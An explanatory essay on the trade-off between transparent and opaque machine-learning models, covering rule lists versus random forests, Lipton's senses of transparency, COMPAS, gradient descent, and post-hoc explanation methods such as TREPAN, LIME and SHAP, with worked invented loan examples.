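# Transparent algorithms, opaque models, and the trade-off between output quality and explainability

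## What are transparent and opaque systems, and what is in dispute?

In machine learning, a program works out from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use it to read scans. A system is transparent when a person can follow how it gets from input to output. It is opaque, or a "black box", when nobody can, or when only its owner can. Researchers, courts and philosophers have considered whether people can learn from transparent algorithms how machine learning works, and whether opaque systems give better results but leave people unable to check them.

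A good deal of the confusion in both debates comes from the word "algorithm", which covers two different things.

### The learning algorithm and the trained model

The learning algorithm is the procedure that fits a model to data. The trained model is what comes out of that procedure: a function that takes a new case and returns an output. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans (the example and its figures are invented). Each record gives the borrower's income, debts, savings, time in the current job and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. An analyst runs one learning algorithm on these records and gets a list of three rules with a default at the end:

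- If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half a year's income, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has no savings and has held the current job for under six months, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

A clerk can apply this with a pencil in under a minute, and a refused applicant can see which line was responsible.

The analyst then runs a second learning algorithm on the same records and gets a random forest. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, and a forest is a large collection of trees whose output is the answer that most of them give. To grow each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the records. At each branch, it looks at a few randomly chosen columns and picks the question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. With 500 trees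 of 200 end points each, the forest contains 99,500 questions. Assessing one applicant takes about eight questions per tree, or about 4,000 comparisons in total, which don't provide a short reason for the forest's answer.

The two learning algorithms compare the other way round. The forest's recipe fits in a few sentences, and a programming student could implement it. Finding the best short rule list is much harder. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sets out the problem as a search for the model with the lowest value of

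$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where the size of a rule list is its number of rules and λ is the price of one more. If λ is 0.01, a further rule earns its place only by cutting the training error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could outlast the universe on a laptop, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS, a learning algorithm that Rudin and her collaborators built for this problem, gets round that with theorems that eliminate most candidates without examining them, plus some specialised programming. So a model that looks like a rule of thumb can come out of an elaborate search, and an unreadable model can come out of a plain recipe. Anyone who calls "the algorithm" transparent has to say which of the two they mean.

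### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The standard vocabulary comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent".

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the rule list but not for the forest. Some large models are still quick to work through. A decision tree with a thousand end points may need only ten questions for any one case, so a clerk could run it without being able to hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.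 Rudin cites the psychological rule that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive meaning on its own, even if nobody can grasp the whole. A rule that tests whether debts exceed half a year's income qualifies, but a rule about "feature 17", a column that an earlier program computed from forty others, does not. Even readable parts can mislead, as Lipton shows with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who reads that weight in isolation could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

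Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks (models built from many layers of simple numerical units). Engineers can write down every step of the training procedure, but that isn't enough for this kind of transparency because, in his account, they don't understand why the procedure works so well and cannot guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem.

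Later authors changed the meaning of the third term, which can confuse readers. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to how the trained model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does much the same. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow under Lipton's original meaning, because a clerk can simulate a three-rule list even if the analyst found it with a crude search that guarantees nothing. Lipton's usage is better because it distinguishes the training procedure from the model it produces.

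He also concludes that no family of models is transparent by nature, a point many advocates of simple models would rather avoid. Transparency depends on the particular model, its size and its reader. A linear model with tens of thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 essay *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity, all of which can occur in the loan example. The first is secrecy. If the bank keeps its rule list confidential, the system is opaque to the applicant even though the model is trivially simple. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, which applies if the bank publishes its code but the applicant cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself. Even if the bank publishes the forest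 and the applicant hires an expert who reads the code fluently, the expert cannot usefully explain why the 500 trees produced a rejection.

A court order can end secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for technical illiteracy, but none of these does much to make the forest understandable. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, which leaves out the reader's own lack of skill. That omission makes sense for a researcher comparing models but less sense for a borrower.

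A common response to the third kind of opacity is to keep the model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc methods, which concern what else people can learn from the model. The bank might run a second program that outputs "refused mainly because of high debt" or shows the applicant three similar borrowers who defaulted. It might also give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as $1,000 less debt. These explanations may be useful, but none of them is the computation the forest performed. With the rule list, the line that triggered the refusal is itself the explanation. Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. Lipton is more accepting of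 them, and points out that people often explain their own decisions after the fact, although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

### Measuring output quality

The two most common measures for comparing models are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer is right. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case is one with the outcome the model is meant to detect, which for the bank is a default.

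Take ten past borrowers, four of whom defaulted, and a model that gives each a risk score from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Risk scores |
|---|---|
| Defaulted | 90, 80, 60, 30 |
| Repaid | 70, 50, 40, 20, 15, 10 |

If the bank treats a score of 55 or more as a prediction of default, the model correctly predicts three of the four defaults and five of the six repayments, so its accuracy is 80%. The AUC is the share of defaulter-repayer pairs in which the defaulter has the higher score. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The defaulters at 90 and 80 score higher than all six repayers, the one at 60 scores higher than five, and the one at 30 scores higher than three. That makes 20 pairs out of 24, an AUC of about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

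Accuracy can change when the AUC doesn't. Lowering the cut-off to 45 reduces accuracy to 70%, because the model now also flags the repayer who scored 50, but the AUC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed. Accuracy can also be high for a useless model. If 95 in 100 borrowers repay, a program that approves everyone is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks all borrowers equally and ties count as half.

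### COMPAS

Much of the argument about opaque systems concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts and corrections departments use to estimate the risk that a person will offend again. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version converts answers to 137 questions, including some about parents' criminal histories and friends' drug use, into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the report a judge receives as having three bars, which show pretrial risk, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violent reoffending. The score compares the defendant with a group of similar people and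 is not a probability for that individual. Northpointe regards the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. *Psychological AI* reports that courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants.

The output quality of COMPAS is moderate. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services tested the probation version and reported an AUC of 0.71, with rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low band, 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band. Rearrest rates rose with the risk band, but nearly half of the "high risk" group had no rearrest in the study. In an experiment described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online participants 50 short descriptions each of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

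Rudin says that COMPAS, which people often cite as a warning about machine learning, is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, and she reads its documentation as showing that people could follow the model if the company released it. On that reading, COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret, though outsiders can't confirm this. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the model from data and concluded that its score does not seem to depend linearly on age, despite what its creator had stated. COMPAS is therefore good evidence about how secrecy affects defendants, but poor evidence about the effects of complexity in learned models.

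### The two claims

The first claim is that finding or studying transparent algorithms can show how machine learning works. Because "algorithm" is ambiguous, the claim can be read in two ways. On one reading, researchers prove things about simple learning algorithms and hope that the results carry over to complicated ones. On the other, they look inside an opaque trained model for a procedure that a person can read. Success at one does not bring success at the other. A proof that training converges would not tell a borrower why she was refused a loan, and a complete account of one network's arithmetic may not explain why training produced it. Both readings also depend on whether findings from small or tidy cases hold in large, messy ones.

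The second claim is that opaque systems often give better outputs but leave the people they affect with no means of testing them. The first part of this claim is that, for a given task and on a stated measure, an opaque model often beats the best transparent model available. Rudin, the best-known critic on this point, calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that the difference in performance is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful columns, but grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Even if she is right, opaque models could still often do better, depending on which tasks one counts.

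The other half concerns the means of testing. "No means" is a strong phrase, since a person may be able to check the facts that went in, the calculation, or whether the output was true, without being able to check all three. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, could check the answers listed on his COMPAS report but not the weights. Rudin recounts that during the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. They could not examine the model, but they had evidence that its output was wrong. A borrower who is refused a loan lacks even that evidence, because she never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it.

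Opaque systems are not always more accurate than transparent ones, and their answers are not always harder to check. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS. If that comparison holds, defendants lost the ability to check the calculation and the courts gained no accuracy. By contrast, an opaque program that finds the factors of a very large number may outperform every readable method, and anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors on a calculator that handles enough digits.

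## Does studying simple algorithms show how machine learning works?

Justin Grandinetti thinks critics of AI should start with linear regression and decision trees, the simple models that machine learning courses usually teach first. The AI consultancy OwnYourAI summarizes his 2026 *AI & Society* article, *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime*, under the same title. Grandinetti objects to describing AI as a black box or as something awe-inspiring (the "sublime" of the title), because he thinks this obscures AI and spares it scrutiny. He also sees pressure from large technology companies to leave decisions about AI to experts. In response, he reads the code of both models and sets out what each can and cannot do.

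Grandinetti's main example is a linear regression on ice cream sales and murder rates. The two have a correlation of 0.924, so a straight line accounts for about 85% of the variation (0.924 squared). Ice cream doesn't cause murder, and the usual explanation is that both rise in hot weather. When Grandinetti controls for temperature, the model accounts for 94.3% of the variation. That increase alone doesn't show that temperature explains the correlation, because adding a variable to a regression never makes its fit to the data worse. A better test would be to check the weight on ice cream sales, which should shrink towards zero once temperature is in the model.

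OwnYourAI says that understanding the code helps people spot the missing variable, which is partly right. Someone who knows that linear regression only finds the best-fitting line also knows that the method does not distinguish causes from coincidences, and will be suspicious of the 0.924. But the code is the same whether or not the data include temperature, so the reader has to know something about summers to think of temperature.

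The case for decision trees is better, because some of their faults follow directly from the learning algorithm and an analyst can know them before training a tree. A tree that predicts an amount normally gives the average value of the training cases that landed at the same end point, so it cannot predict anything larger than the largest value in its training data. A standard tree also splits on one column at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. And it favours columns with many distinct values, because they offer more possible splits and so more chances that one looks good by luck.

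More real systems can be read this way than talk of black boxes suggests. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon points out that many of the well-known systems criticized for bias used regressions, decision trees or rule lists, and that journalists often describe simple and complex systems in the same terms. But image recognition and chatbots use large neural networks, and the question is whether knowing the learning algorithm helps people understand them as much.

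### One step of gradient descent

Engineers train nearly all neural networks with some version of gradient descent, and the method is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a bank wants to predict how much it will lose on a loan, in thousands of dollars, from two inputs: the number of missed payments, $x_1$, and the borrower's debts as a multiple of yearly income, $x_2$. The model has two weights:

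$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The bank has one past record (again invented). The borrower missed one payment, owed twice her income, and cost the bank $5,000, so $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and the target $y$ is 5. Training starts with both weights at zero, so the prediction $\hat{y}$ is 0 and the error $\hat{y} - y$ is −5.

Gradient descent asks how quickly the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves each weight in the direction that reduces it. If the loss is half the squared error, calculus gives the rule

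$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(\hat{y} - y)\,x_i$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1, the first weight becomes 0 − 0.1 × (−5) × 1 = 0.5 and the second becomes 0 − 0.1 × (−5) × 2 = 1. The new prediction is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so one step has halved the error. The next step halves it again, and the weights approach 1 and 2, which predict exactly 5.

The same arithmetic shows how training can fail. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step would change the weights to 2.5 and 5 and the prediction to 12.5, further from the target than before, and each later step would increase the error.

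So far there is nothing mysterious here. But suppose the analyst starts from weights of 3 and 0 instead.

| | Start at 0 and 0 | Start at 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after one step | 0.5 and 1 | 3.2 and 0.4 |
| Prediction after one step | 2.5 | 4 |
| Weights at the end of training | 1 and 2 | 3.4 and 0.8 |
| Final prediction for the past borrower | 5 | 5 |
| Final prediction for a new borrower with three missed payments and debts equal to her income | 5 | 11 |

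Both models were trained with the same rule, data and learning rate, and both fit the bank's record perfectly. But one predicts a loss of $5,000 on the new borrower and the other predicts $11,000. One record isn't enough to determine two weights, so the final weights also depend on the starting weights.

For this model, more data solves the problem. If the bank adds a second record, for a borrower who missed three payments, had debts equal to her income and also cost the bank $5,000, only the weights 1 and 2 fit both records. Gradient descent will then reach those weights from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. This is the kind of guarantee Lipton had in mind when he called linear models algorithmically transparent.

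A large network uses the same rule with millions or billions of weights, but the guarantee no longer holds. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the weights multiply one another and the loss can have many low points instead of one. There are also often more weights than training examples, as in the case of the bank with a single record.

Joshua Kroll (2018) observes in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that computers are deterministic and that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that needs randomness. If they fix the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, they can get the same network twice. But nobody has a general way to work out from the training rule which function the network will learn. Engineers have to run the training, and the result is a very long list of numbers.

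### Burrell's digit reader and spam filter

Jenna Burrell, whose essay *How the Machine "Thinks"* gave the three sources of opacity, used two small programs to test whether an expert could read the reasons for an output from that list. Neither program was secret, and she could read the code of both, so any remaining opacity had to come from machine learning itself.

Burrell's first example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in a middle, "hidden" layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels and sends the result to ten output units, one for each digit. The digit with the highest output is the network's answer. A network of the size used in teaching, with 400 pixels, 25 hidden units and ten outputs, has 10,285 adjustable numbers. Burrell displayed the hidden layer's weights as small pictures to see which parts of the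 image each unit responded to. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 might mention two closed loops, and for a 7 a horizontal bar and a slanting stroke. Burrell did not find the task broken down into features like these in the pictures. She thought this unsurprising, because people use machine learning for tasks where explicit rules work badly.

Her second program was a spam filter that used a support vector machine. This learning algorithm looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, here spam and legitimate mail. The filter treats an email as a "bag of words", ignoring word order, and adds up the weights it gives to the words that occur. Burrell considered a Nigerian advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises the reader a share of a fortune. The filter has no representation of the story by which people recognise this kind of scam.

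In an example with invented weights, "our" counts 0.5, "dollar" 0.3 and "please" 0.2, and the filter sends any email that scores above 0.8 to the spam folder. An email with all three words scores 1.0 and is blocked, but without "our" it would score 0.5 and get through. A person can follow every step and still find this a strange reason for calling an email a fraud.

The two programs don't support the same conclusion, though. In the spam filter, each weight belongs to a readable word, and the sum of the weights is the reason for the output, even if it isn't a reason a person would give. The hidden units of the digit network have no such labels, so it is the better example of a computation that people cannot follow. Even there, Burrell's evidence is her own inspection of one small network, and her failure to see a method in the weights doesn't prove that there was none. Other researchers have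 since used much more elaborate tools to recover readable algorithms from some small networks.

### Wolfram's minimal models

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, suspects that often there is no method to find. In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he studies models simple enough that every part of training is visible. One is a grid of black and white cells. Each cell's colour depends on the three nearest cells in the row above, according to one of two fixed rules, and training adjusts which rule applies at each position. At each step, Wolfram changes the rule at one random position, runs the grid again, and keeps the change if the result is no further from the goal. The goal might be a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after a set number of rows.

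This crude procedure works. Wolfram could inspect the successful grids cell by cell, with no hidden layers or long decimals in the way, but they looked like a mess. Different runs reached the same goal through quite different patterns, and he could not pick out parts with separate functions, as one can in an engineered machine. His explanation is that the space of possible computations is so rich that a search will usually find something that happens to do what is needed. A grid with only 200 adjustable positions allows 2²⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10⁶⁰, and the search does not favour those with a short description. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around rather than from shaped bricks.

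He connects this with what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. If trained networks are like this, a complete record of the calculation might be the only full explanation of an output.

Wolfram's essay is awkward for both sides of this debate. He learned something about machine learning by studying simple, fully visible systems, as the optimists recommend, but he learned that nobody may be able to explain a system even when all of it is visible. It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because the essay rests on small demonstrations and an analogy. He has no proof that a network trained on language or images must have as little structure. Real data have regularities that his toy goals lack, and a network might do well by using them.

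### Kroll's reply

Kroll would say that people who inspect weights and cells are looking for understanding in the wrong place. He calls the idea of an inscrutable system a "category error". In his view, critics examine a tool's mechanics when they should ask the people who designed and deployed it why they thought it fit for the job. He proposes two ways of understanding a system that don't require anyone to follow its calculations.

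One way to explain a system is through its design: what the system is for, who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why. Aircraft engineers, for instance, start from a property that must always hold, such as "when the pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the plane moves". They therefore fit several actuators, so that the others still work if one fails. They can then write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system does what it should.

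The other way is to examine inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is an audit of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. ProPublica could establish this from outside, without seeing how Northpointe weighed the factors.

This is a good answer to the claim that opaque systems are beyond all control. Kroll's yes also differs from Grandinetti's, since Kroll holds that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. But he gets to "no system is wholly inscrutable" partly by broadening what counts as understanding. Suppose a bank tests its random forest on 2,000 loans that it kept out of the training data, and the forest classifies 85% of them correctly. The bank now has a reason to trust the forest, but it knows no more about how the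 forest classified any one application.

Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, and that audits may fail to uncover how a system works. But he argues that the operators chose to build it that way, and that deploying an inadequate system is malpractice.

Kroll's own credit example shows why the mechanism still matters. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so repay more often. He says that reviewers should reject such a model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers will see clothing at once if it is a column in a regression, but if the model is a network that takes video interviews as input, they first have to suspect that it uses clothing and then devise a test for it.

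### What the learning algorithm explains

Knowing the learning algorithm is most useful for explaining how a model behaves over many cases. The gradient descent example shows that training error falls because each sufficiently small step moves the weights in a direction that reduces it. It also shows why a model can overfit, which means doing well on its training data but badly on new cases. The update rule uses only training records, so it does not take new borrowers into account.

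A simple example shows how much overfitting can increase error on new cases. Suppose that a true pattern correctly predicts repayment for 90% of borrowers, and the other 10% go against it by chance. A decision tree that keeps splitting until every past borrower has her own end point has no training error. But when a new borrower lands on one of those end points, the tree predicts that she will have the same outcome as the past borrower there. This prediction is wrong whenever exactly one of the two goes against the pattern, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A model that had learned only the pattern would be wrong in 10% of cases.

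Some of this knowledge carries over to opaque models built from simple parts. If no single tree can predict a loss larger than any in the bank's records, a forest that averages 500 trees can't either, and the bank can know this without reading the forest's 99,500 questions.

Lessons from simple algorithms apply less consistently to deep networks. Many deep networks have more than enough weights to memorise their training data and still do well on new cases, which is unexpected under the textbook account of overfitting. *Assessing deep learning* (Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as technical mastery combined with mystery about how these systems perform so well and why they reach particular outputs.

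Understanding the learning algorithm helps least with explaining a particular decision, which is the explanation that matters to the person affected. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Advait Sarkar doubts that people can expect an explanation for every prediction once models approach the scale of a brain, and thinks that knowing how such models function is less of an advantage than it seems. If a network refuses a borrower, the reason depends on the weights produced by one training run on one bank's records. A description of gradient descent can't explain the refusal because it would be the same if the network had approved her.

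## Can a simple copy explain an opaque model?

A bank that cannot interpret its random forest can train a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate it and interpret that instead. If this works, the bank can give refused borrowers a reason and keep whatever accuracy the forest provides.

### Copying a whole model

To build a surrogate for the whole forest, the bank records the forest's answer for each past borrower and fits a small decision tree to those answers instead of the true loan outcomes. It then runs both models on new borrowers and counts how often they give the same answer. That share is the tree's fidelity, which differs from its accuracy because a tree that matched all the forest's answers, including the wrong ones, would have perfect fidelity.

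In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an early algorithm of this kind, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Many other methods for extracting rules from neural networks require the network to have been built or trained in a certain way. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it would work on the bank's forest too.

Decision trees usually have less data for choosing their lower questions, because each question divides the records. After four questions, 10,000 loans have shrunk to about 600 per branch. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up extra cases. If a branch covers borrowers with two missed payments and no savings, it generates random borrowers who fit that description and gets the network's output for each. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

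To decide where to grow the tree next, TREPAN picks the end point with the highest value of

$$\text{share of cases that reach it} \times (1 - \text{fidelity there})$$

An end point that 30% of borrowers reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.06. One that 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025, so the algorithm splits it later. Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 questions and compared the results with trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees directly from the data.

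| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters wasn't statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, against 155 for C4.5. So a bank could train an opaque model, extract a tree from it and use the tree for its decisions. On these tasks, the extracted trees were one to three points less accurate than the opaque models.

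The trees are less convincing as explanations of the networks. On promoters, the tree gave the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was copying (85.7%). The task has only two answers, so the tree and the network disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, the tree was wrong in 12.4%, and they disagreed in 14.3%, so both were wrong in only about 3.8%. The tree therefore reproduced about two in five of the network's errors, and anyone who used it to look for the network's mistakes would have missed most of them.

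A bigger tree can match the model it copies more closely, but eventually it becomes too big to read. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that produces a range of trees, so users can choose their own balance between readability and fidelity. The program checks that no similar tree would improve one without reducing the other.

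### Explaining one output with LIME

A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know why, and explaining that doesn't require a copy of the whole forest. A much simpler model may be enough to describe how the forest classifies applications like hers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?*

LIME makes many altered versions of her application and gets the forest's output for each. It gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original, and fits a linear model with only a few features to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

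$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $x$ is her application and $z$ is an altered version of it. The simple model $g$ takes as input $z'$, a readable description of $z$, such as a list of which words an email contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set that penalty to infinity for any $g$ with more than a chosen number of features, which rules out every such model.

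The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME's explanations were approximate, but they were enough to show that the model was broken. Some of its answers depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The problem didn't show up in the model's 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data, because those posts had the same headers.

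Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, since the colour is in all of them. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear model will fit it well, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is.

### Dividing up an output with SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took another approach. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), splits one output into a contribution from each feature. It borrows a formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had asked how the members of a team should share what they earn together:

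$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ take the applicant's own values. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

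Two features are enough to see how it works. Suppose the bank's model gives these (invented) probabilities of default:

| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 10% | 30% |
| Missed payments | 20% | 80% |

The applicant has missed payments and high debts, so her figure is 80%, 70 points above the 10% for a borrower with neither. If missed payments are counted first, they add 10 points and the debts then add 60. If the debts are counted first, they add 20 and missed payments then add 50. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points for missed payments and 40 for debts, which add up to the 70. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, so programs often estimate the values or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

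Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a class that includes six earlier methods, only one way of assigning contributions has a set of properties they consider desirable. The proof takes $v$ as given, but somebody has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. A common choice is to fill in values from other people's records. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that this creates unrealistic cases when features depend on each other. The bank's program might run the forest on a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The forest will return a number, even though no borrower in its training data was anything like him.

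### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If a copy matched the original perfectly, the bank could use the copy instead. If the match is imperfect, the copy is wrong for some people, and someone who receives an explanation can't know whether to trust it.

Suppose a surrogate tree has 95% fidelity and the bank has 1,000 applicants. The tree gives the same answer as the forest for 950 of them and the opposite answer for 50. Those 50 may be concentrated among the people the forest refused. If the forest refused 200 people and the tree would have approved 30 of them, the tree cannot explain 15% of the refusals. If the forest refused only 50 people, a tree that approves everyone would also have 95% fidelity, but it would explain none of the refusals.

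Rudin overstates one point, because the bank can run both models on every applicant and so knows exactly which 50 explanations to withhold. It then owes those 50 applicants a different explanation.

The other 950 are harder to deal with, because a copy can reach the same answer for a different reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a copy could use race instead and still match most of the outputs. The copy would then suggest that the original's predictions were based on race, when they were based on age and criminal history. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't apply to ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which didn't require a copy of the model.

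LIME and SHAP are less prone to this mistake when they work with the model's own inputs, because they change those inputs and rerun the model. If race isn't one of the inputs, they can't attribute any of the prediction to it. But this requires being able to run the model, which outsiders could not do with COMPAS. Separately changing inputs that normally go together also produces impossible cases like the 19-year-old with 25 years of service.

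The other half of the dilemma, that a perfect copy makes the original unnecessary, applies only to a copy of the whole model, where it is a good argument for using the copy. A local copy, such as a linear model, could match the forest exactly on applications close to one borrower's and be useless for everybody else, so the bank would still need the forest. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and ask only that it be faithful near the prediction being explained.

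A partial explanation can escape the dilemma in a similar way. Suppose the forest refuses every possible applicant with three or more missed payments. That rule is short and exactly true, but it can't replace the forest, because most applicants have missed fewer. The dilemma therefore rules out less than Rudin suggests. Her objection holds against a single small tree meant to account for everyone, but a local explanation can be both accurate and useful, as long as people know which cases it covers. LIME doesn't make that easy, since a borrower who halves her debts may have moved outside the range in which the linear model fits. Anyone with access to the forest can check a counterfactual explanation by running the forest once more.

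### When explanations disagree

The size of the neighbourhood also changes the explanation. Suppose that, in the table of default probabilities, LIME gives almost no weight to the borrower with no missed payments and low debts, because she differs from the applicant in both respects. A linear model that fits the other three cases exactly then assigns 50 points to missed payments and 60 to debts. If all four cases count equally, the best fit assigns 30 and 40, the same as SHAP. Both calculations are correct, and both explain the opaque model's prediction for the same applicant.

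In a 2022 preprint, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called conflicts of this kind "the disagreement problem". Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, cite the preprint for the claim that methods routinely disagree about which features drive a prediction. So with more features, methods can differ in how they rank the features as well as in the sizes they assign to them.

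Some of these conflicts are harmless, because two methods can measure different things and both be correct. Molnar and colleagues had shown this two years before the preprint. They trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random number, and it overfitted. SHAP gave the columns some importance because the model used them. A method that measures how much each column helps on new data gave them none, because none of them helped.

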